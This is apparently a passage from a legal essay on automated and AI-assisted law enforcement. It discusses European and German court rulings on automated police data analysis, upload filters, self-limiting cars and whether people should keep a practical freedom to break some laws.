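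A court might not accept the comparison with a speed camera, which never captures a law-abiding driver's identity. The video system captures everyone's identity and then hides it. The state can reverse the anonymisation, and parliament can later add reasons for doing so. A colleague who knows that someone limps and takes the 7:40 train may recognise them even as a dark shape. Revocable anonymisation still improves on ordinary video because it makes casual abuse much harder, but it cannot satisfy someone who objects to having to pass a test at all.

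### Whether the courts now give clear guidance

Since Rademacher's chapter appeared, two rulings have given legislators much more specific rules. In the first, on passenger data, the European Court required targeted, specific and non-discriminatory search criteria, and a human check of every match before the authorities act. This partly confirms Rademacher's proposals, as he had demanded something similar of patterns in 2017.

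The European judges reached a different conclusion from Rademacher on AI. The directive refers to "pre-determined" criteria, and they concluded that authorities may not use self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention. They were concerned partly because such systems are opaque, and greater accuracy would not make them less opaque.

The German ruling followed in February 2023. Hesse had bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir that links separate police databases, and ran it as "hessenDATA". The state defended its law partly by citing the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, during which authorities had not shared information properly. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023), 2,099 people had access to the platform and used it in about 14,000 cases a year, some 12,000 of them as a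 precaution against future crimes rather than to avert a danger. The judges found this precautionary power unconstitutional and also voided a similar provision in Hamburg that the police there had never used. As bidt notes, Hesse was not using AI, but the Court set its standards as though it were, because the statute would have allowed it.

The judges did not forbid such analysis. They made the conditions depend on how deeply it intrudes:

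| What the statute allows | When the police may use it |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as detailed profiles of people or open-ended searches across large databases | Only if there is an identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty, the state's existence or something comparably important |
| Less serious intrusion, because the statute restricts the data and methods | If there is an identifiable danger to something of considerable weight, or without one if the aim is to protect something especially important |
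| Results that officers could have obtained by hand, only more slowly, or a search for dangerous places without information on individuals | Observing the purposes for which the police collected the data may be enough |

An identifiable danger requires facts that indicate what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. General experience is not enough. If legislators want to allow an analysis before such a danger exists, they must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

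The Federal Constitutional Court agreed with Rademacher that making the police more effective is a legitimate aim and that automation can help prevent discrimination. It also treated a quick comparison without consequences for unmatched people as a lighter burden. But it disagreed with him on the central question. An open search, which starts without known facts and looks for statistical oddities, is more likely to discover an unknown danger. The judges recognised this advantage but still considered such a search the more serious interference, because it can lead to investigations of people who gave no cause for them. Smart law enforcement is therefore subject to stricter legal requirements because of its ability to produce suspicion, which is also what makes it useful.

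It is debatable whether this amounts to clear guidance. In the lecture *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, Brodowski (2024), a law professor at Saarland University, finds some guidance for legislators but calls the balancing test complex and ambiguous. One gap is whether "self-learning" covers a program that is trained on examples and then frozen, as developers often do, so that it no longer changes while the police use it. Such a program raises the German judges' worry, because it derived its patterns from data, but not the European judges' main concern, which was that a program could alter its own criteria in operation. Neither ruling dealt with cameras that detect behaviour, so legislators must infer the rules for these from cases about bookings, databases and number plates.

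Legislators bear some of the blame as well. *Constitutionalizing Mass Surveillance in the EU* finds that the courts have now developed a significant body of standards, but that states are "still reluctant" to adopt them. Germany offers examples from after the 2023 ruling. The civil rights group GFF, which supported the complaints that led to that ruling, says in *Information and resources on automated data analysis* that Bavaria's police used their Palantir platform for at least a year without any legal basis, and that Hesse's new law leaves essential rules to the police themselves. GFF is a party to the disputes over both states' laws, so this is an advocate's account. But if its description of Hesse is right, vague guidance is not the problem there, because the judges had said plainly that parliament itself must set the basic limits on data and methods.

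The 2023 ruling has not stopped parliaments from allowing police to analyse their data automatically. In November 2025, Baden-Württemberg changed its police law to introduce this power, and North Rhine-Westphalia extensively revised the power it already had. North Rhine-Westphalia's police may still use Gotham. In April 2026, GFF commented on draft federal laws that would give similar powers to the Federal Criminal Police Office, the Federal Police and prosecuting authorities.

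The Constitutional Court has not yet ruled on whether the newer laws follow its instructions. In February 2026 it declined to hear GFF's complaint against North Rhine-Westphalia's law, which the state had by then amended. Such a refusal does not mean that a law is constitutional. In deciding the complaints against Hesse and Bavaria, the judges could clarify how much parliament may leave to the police and how far a program may go in searching for unidentified suspects.

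## Whether people should stay free to break some laws

Suppose police software rarely flags anyone by mistake, treats every group alike and deletes the data it does not need, and the courts have approved the statute that authorizes it. The state could catch nearly every offender, and people who obey the law would barely notice. Anyone who still objected would have to explain what is wrong with perfect enforcement itself.

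Rademacher's chapter ends on this problem. His phrase "forces us to decide", quoted in the review in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*, suggests a collective decision, so people could not claim the freedom to disobey merely because their conscience told them to. He addresses his recommendations to legislators and law enforcement agencies, so the decision presumably falls mainly to parliaments. Some local politicians have already made such decisions. In 2013, after a citizens' initiative, Iowa City in the United States restricted traffic cameras, drones and number-plate readers, and repealed the ordinance that had allowed automatic traffic enforcement.

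### From punishing a breach to preventing it

A parliament that keeps some gaps in enforcement and closes others needs reasons for its choices. Rademacher (2020), in *Of New Technologies and Old Laws*, looked for such reasons in constitutional law. The article is mainly about impossibility structures, which prevent people from breaking a law instead of punishing them afterwards. The American legal scholar Michael Rich defined the term in 2013 and credited it to his colleague Edward Cheng.

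Rademacher's examples include upload filters and self-driving cars. An upload filter compares each video with a database of protected works and rejects any match before anyone can see it. A self-driving car's software keeps it within the speed limit, even if the passenger wants to go faster.

Günther (2020), a legal theorist in Frankfurt, explains in *Von normativen zu smarten Ordnungen?* ("From Normative to Smart Orders?") why this differs from stricter policing. Günther distinguishes between measures that influence a person's decision and measures that replace it. More surveillance makes speeding riskier, but drivers still decide how fast to go. A speed bump leaves them little choice unless they are willing to damage the car. If the car brakes by itself, the driver does not even need to know that there is a limit. Günther admits that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of measure,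 since people who know that someone is always watching may also feel they have no choice.

In 2020 German law did not yet allow impossibility structures of this kind in cars. Rademacher pointed out that the Road Traffic Act required that drivers be able to override or switch off automated driving functions at any time. A 2019 EU regulation requires speed assistance in new cars, but drivers must still be able to go faster than the system suggests.

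### Why the usual objections lose force

Lawyers would normally object to upload filters with the same arguments they use against surveillance. Rademacher thinks these arguments become weaker as AI improves. In his view, accurate filters, like accurate cameras, would do little to deter lawful conduct.

Overbreadth is a more serious problem today. A filter that cannot recognise a parody blocks people who have done nothing wrong, which gives it a wide scatter range. Techdirt's *Top EU Court Hands Down Judgment On Upload Filters* (2022) describes Poland's challenge to the EU copyright rule that in effect requires upload filters. Poland argued that the rule infringed freedom of expression. The European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge in April 2022, but said that a filter which cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content would be incompatible with that freedom. A flawless filter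 would meet this condition.

The third objection is that machines cannot take context into account. In 2014 a German legal scholar argued that logical systems could not apply legal language because its meaning depends so much on the situation. Rademacher found this plausible at the time but thought that neural networks had made the argument outdated, since they do not follow strict logic. He conceded that their opacity creates new problems. Later developments have mostly proved him right about context. Kolt's *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists interpreting contracts and researching statutes among the tasks that AI systems now perform, though lawyers dispute how reliably they do so.

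Günther argued in 2020 that technical systems must first turn vague rules into unambiguous ones. That argument is less convincing now, but his related point about responsibility holds up better. When an official or a citizen applies a rule, others can demand reasons and criticise them, and courts develop the law partly through such disputes. If software prevents a car from accelerating, there may be no occasion for a dispute, even if the software assessed the situation perfectly.

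### What a right to violate the law would protect

Rademacher therefore looks for an objection that would hold even if the technology were flawless. He starts by noting that legislators wrote today's laws for a state that could only carry out spot checks. Complete enforcement makes these laws stricter in practice, even though parliament has not changed them. For example, a speed limit enforced on every metre of road is stricter than the same limit enforced now and then.

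He calls the "right to violate the law" a search term, a label under which lawyers could look for limits on technology that enforces compliance. Günther thinks that a legal system would contradict itself if it literally gave citizens a right to break its rules. But he also holds that every rule presupposes people who can break it, because a rule is a reason for acting, and only someone who could act otherwise needs a reason. The right would not be contradictory if it only restricted how the state may enforce its rules. The state could still punish offenders but could not always make the offence impossible.

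German law already has a rule that works this way. The Basic Law forbids censorship, and German lawyers understand this as a ban on making people submit their work to the state for approval before publication. Prosecutors can still charge the author of an illegal text afterwards, and a court can stop a particular publication with an interim injunction, but the state may not check everything in advance. Even an infallible censor who suppressed only illegal texts would violate the ban.

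*The digital prior restraints* (Vargas, 2025) applies the comparison to upload filters. In 1971, American judges complained that they needed more time to decide whether the government could stop two newspapers from publishing a report on the Vietnam War. Filters now make millions of such decisions, and some companies boast of blocking content before any user could see it.

The comparison has a legal weakness, because platforms run these filters while the ban on censorship binds the state. The European Commission's 2016 proposal named "effective content recognition technologies" as an example of what platforms should use. The final directive dropped that wording and left platforms to work out how to comply. Heldt, in *Upload-Filters*, asks what remains of freedom of expression when companies delete posts under an agreement with a public authority, since fundamental rights in principle bind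 only the state. Some German lawyers have long wanted to extend the ban to private actors. One difficulty, Rademacher notes, is that without recognition software, platforms could not enforce their own standards and might turn into "garbage dumps".

It is also unclear how far the model applies beyond speech. The ban on censorship exists because a government that approves texts in advance controls what the public can learn and discuss, and stopping drunk people from driving gives a government no comparable power. A court can also often remedy a libel after publication, but it can do nothing for a pedestrian whom a drunk driver has killed.

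The model also does not help against the technology in Rademacher's chapter, because a ban that allows punishment afterwards is compatible with cameras that detect every offence and a computer that fines every offender. He needs a further argument to limit detection as well.

### What the courts have said about limited enforcement

Rademacher finds support in two judgments on surveillance. In *Jones*, the American case about the GPS tracker, Justice Alito wrote that before computers the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for weeks took so many officers that the police rarely did it. When technology removes such a practical limit, judges may have to replace it with a legal one, as they did in *Carpenter*.

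This supports the premise that liberty has depended partly on the state's limited resources, but not a freedom to commit offences, because Alito was concerned with the privacy of people's movements, most of which are lawful. He also thought legislators might be best placed to solve the problem.

The other judgment is the German Constitutional Court's 2018 number-plate decision. Rademacher rejects other scholars' proposals as too vague and turns to paragraph 94 of the decision, where the judges make their exception for risky activities and for people who control particular sources of danger. This offers a usable criterion. Drivers and factory operators expose others to danger, so the state may check them more or less at will, but it may not do the same to people walking across a square.

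Applied to impossibility structures, the criterion would allow more control over cars than over conversations, which seems sensible. However, it depends only on the danger of the activity, not on the seriousness of the offence. A system against worn tyres would therefore be easier to justify than one that detects stabbings in a pedestrian zone. A parliament would probably want to consider both danger and seriousness.

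The judges were concerned with law-abiding drivers and did not intend to protect offenders. Rademacher also relies on paragraph 100, but the point he takes from it is one factor in an "overall assessment" of whether the checks are proportionate, and a strong enough public interest can outweigh it. The decision therefore gives him a criterion for limiting control, but the right to violate the law is his own construction.

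### A car that cannot exceed the limit

Imagine a car that never exceeds the speed limit and has no override. One night its owner is driving a friend with a severe allergic reaction to a hospital 20 kilometres away. The road is empty. At the limit of 70 km/h the journey takes about 17 minutes, but at 100 km/h it would take 12.

German law may allow this driver to speed. A person who breaks a rule to avert an immediate danger acts lawfully if there is no other way to avert it and the interest being protected clearly outweighs the harm. If an ambulance could have helped just as quickly, the driver does not have this defence. The car prevents speeding in both cases, including the one where the law may permit it.

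Engineers could solve this in at least two ways. They could give the car an emergency button, record each use and let the authorities ask for an explanation later. The button would work reliably for the friend, but other drivers could press it too, so speeding would again be possible and punishable. Or they could let the car assess the emergency itself, perhaps by listening to the passengers or calling a doctor. Speeding without a good reason would then remain impossible, but someone could die if the assessment was wrong. The button seems better for such rare and grave cases, because a few minutes of unjustified speeding usually do less harm than preventing someone from speeding in a real emergency.

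Neither solution involves a right to break the law, because the driver in the emergency was not breaking it. Many complaints about rigid machines are likewise about the need for better exceptions, which better software or an override can provide.

The harder case is a commuter who drives at 60 km/h in a 50 km/h zone because she is late for work. She has no excuse, and she saves two minutes over ten kilometres. By the rule of thumb that German driving schools teach, she needs 54 metres to stop instead of 40. If a child ran into the road 45 metres ahead, a driver keeping to the limit could stop in time, but she could not. Driving is also the standard example of a risky activity, so on the criterion from the 2018 decision the state could install the limiter, and the right to violate the law would not protect speeding, one of the most common violations.

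That seems the right result, but the spot-check argument has some force. If officials set the limit at 50 because they expected people to drive at 55, a limiter enforces a stricter rule than they intended. They should review speed limits before making them impossible to break, and might raise them on some roads.

### What society gains from imperfect enforcement

In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015), Hartzog, Conti and colleagues share the view that legislators wrote laws with "implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They divide enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can do all three by photographing a car, looking up its owner and posting the fine. They propose that anyone who automates one stage should preserve inefficiency in another, for example by having an officer decide whether a photographed driver deserves a fine. They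 think humans, though slow, are better at taking circumstances into account.

Rademacher considers the proposal by Hartzog and colleagues to keep humans involved arbitrary and unlikely to be effective. He has a point. An overworked office that drops every tenth fine does so regardless of who deserves leniency, and an officer with discretion may use it to help people who resemble him. Hartzog and colleagues make a stronger case for discretion than for inefficiency itself, because only discretion allows someone to respond to a good reason for leniency.

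The sociologist Niklas Luhmann offered a different defence of rule-breaking. He observed that organisations face conflicting demands that no set of rules can fully reconcile, so some breaches are useful to them. Employees know this, which is why working strictly to rule can serve as a form of strike. A city may likewise benefit from illegal stopping if its delivery drivers could hardly work without it. But a company usually bears the consequences of the breaches it tolerates, while a breach tolerated by the state may affect someone else, such as a cyclist who has to swerve around a delivery van.

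Disobedience can also help to change bad laws. Kolt warns that AI agents could discover and penalise even the smallest breaches, which would make civil disobedience much harder. People who want to challenge a law in court might face sanctions before a judge has heard them. West Germany, for example, punished sex between men until 1969. If the police had been able to detect every such act, few of those men would have been free to show their neighbours that the law was cruel and pointless.

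Reformers have also argued the opposite. President Ulysses Grant told Americans in 1869 that strict enforcement was the most effective way to get bad laws repealed, because lax enforcement spares most people the experience of them. This is plausible for speeding, where the fines would reach millions of voters, but much less so for a law against a small and despised minority, whose suffering the majority may not notice or may even welcome. The history of the West German law partly supports both sides. Gaps in enforcement allowed many men to live in relative peace, but courts still convicted about 50,000 between 1949 and 1969, and the gaps may have made it easier for everyone else to ignore those convicted.

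Other critics worry about what happens to people who no longer need to decide whether to obey. *Automated law enforcement* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2025) defends a legal order based mainly on voluntary compliance and mutual trust. Von Ungern-Sternberg also fears that automation will hinder legal change and give more power to digital companies and possibly the executive. Yet she relies largely on existing law, including data protection, freedom of expression and the right to human review. Some of the breaches she wants to protect, such as whistleblowing, are already lawful under certain conditions. If existing law is enough, a separate right to violate the law adds little.

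A supporter of impossibility structures might reply that citizens can agree to them. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and a parliament could likewise make it impossible for its citizens to speed. Günther answers that Ulysses chose his own restraint, for one known temptation and a limited time. With smart technology, companies or officials usually choose the restraints for others, who often cannot see how they work. This is a good reason to demand a clear statute and an end date, but a weaker reason to reject a speed limiter that parliament has openly debated and can remove.

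### What imperfect enforcement costs

Gaps in enforcement do harm, often to people other than the lawbreaker. Nobody has a right to hit a spouse or empty a pensioner's bank account, and it would be perverse to tell the victims that society had preserved the offender's freedom to disobey. The German constitution obliges the state to protect life and physical safety. It leaves parliament much choice about how to do so, but a parliament that rejected an accurate and harmless tool against violence would need a better reason than the value of disobedience. Cheng similarly argued in 2006 that the freedom to break the law reduces other freedoms. A woman who avoids a park at night because of the men there, for example, has lost some of her freedom of movement.

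Gaps in enforcement also benefit some people more than others. A drug user with a large flat runs less risk of arrest than one who has to use drugs in a park, and a company with good lawyers can treat fines as a business expense. In 2004 the German Constitutional Court struck down the 1997 and 1998 tax on private gains from selling securities, because the authorities had so little means of checking that in effect only honest people paid. The court thus treated a structural gap in enforcement as a violation of equality, which is hard to reconcile with a constitutional right to keep such gaps.

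People who defend gaps in enforcement usually argue that many laws are too strict. Rich writes of people expecting a "sporting chance" of getting away with an offence. But if a law is too strict, parliament can relax it for everyone by raising a speed limit, decriminalising a drug or writing a margin of tolerance into the rule. Hartzog and colleagues mention that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. Such a margin applies equally to people with and without connections, and nobody has to break the law to benefit from it.

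For trivial offences, this is a better answer than a right to violate the law, provided that parliament revises its rules before automated enforcement begins. It does not help where those in power want the bad law. A majority persecuting a minority, or a government banning protests, will not add a margin of tolerance or an exemption for the people it is targeting. The case for keeping disobedience possible is therefore strongest for laws on speech, assembly and private life, where perfect enforcement could silence the people who would otherwise campaign for repeal. It is weakest for laws against violence and dangerous driving, because breaking them mostly hurts other people.
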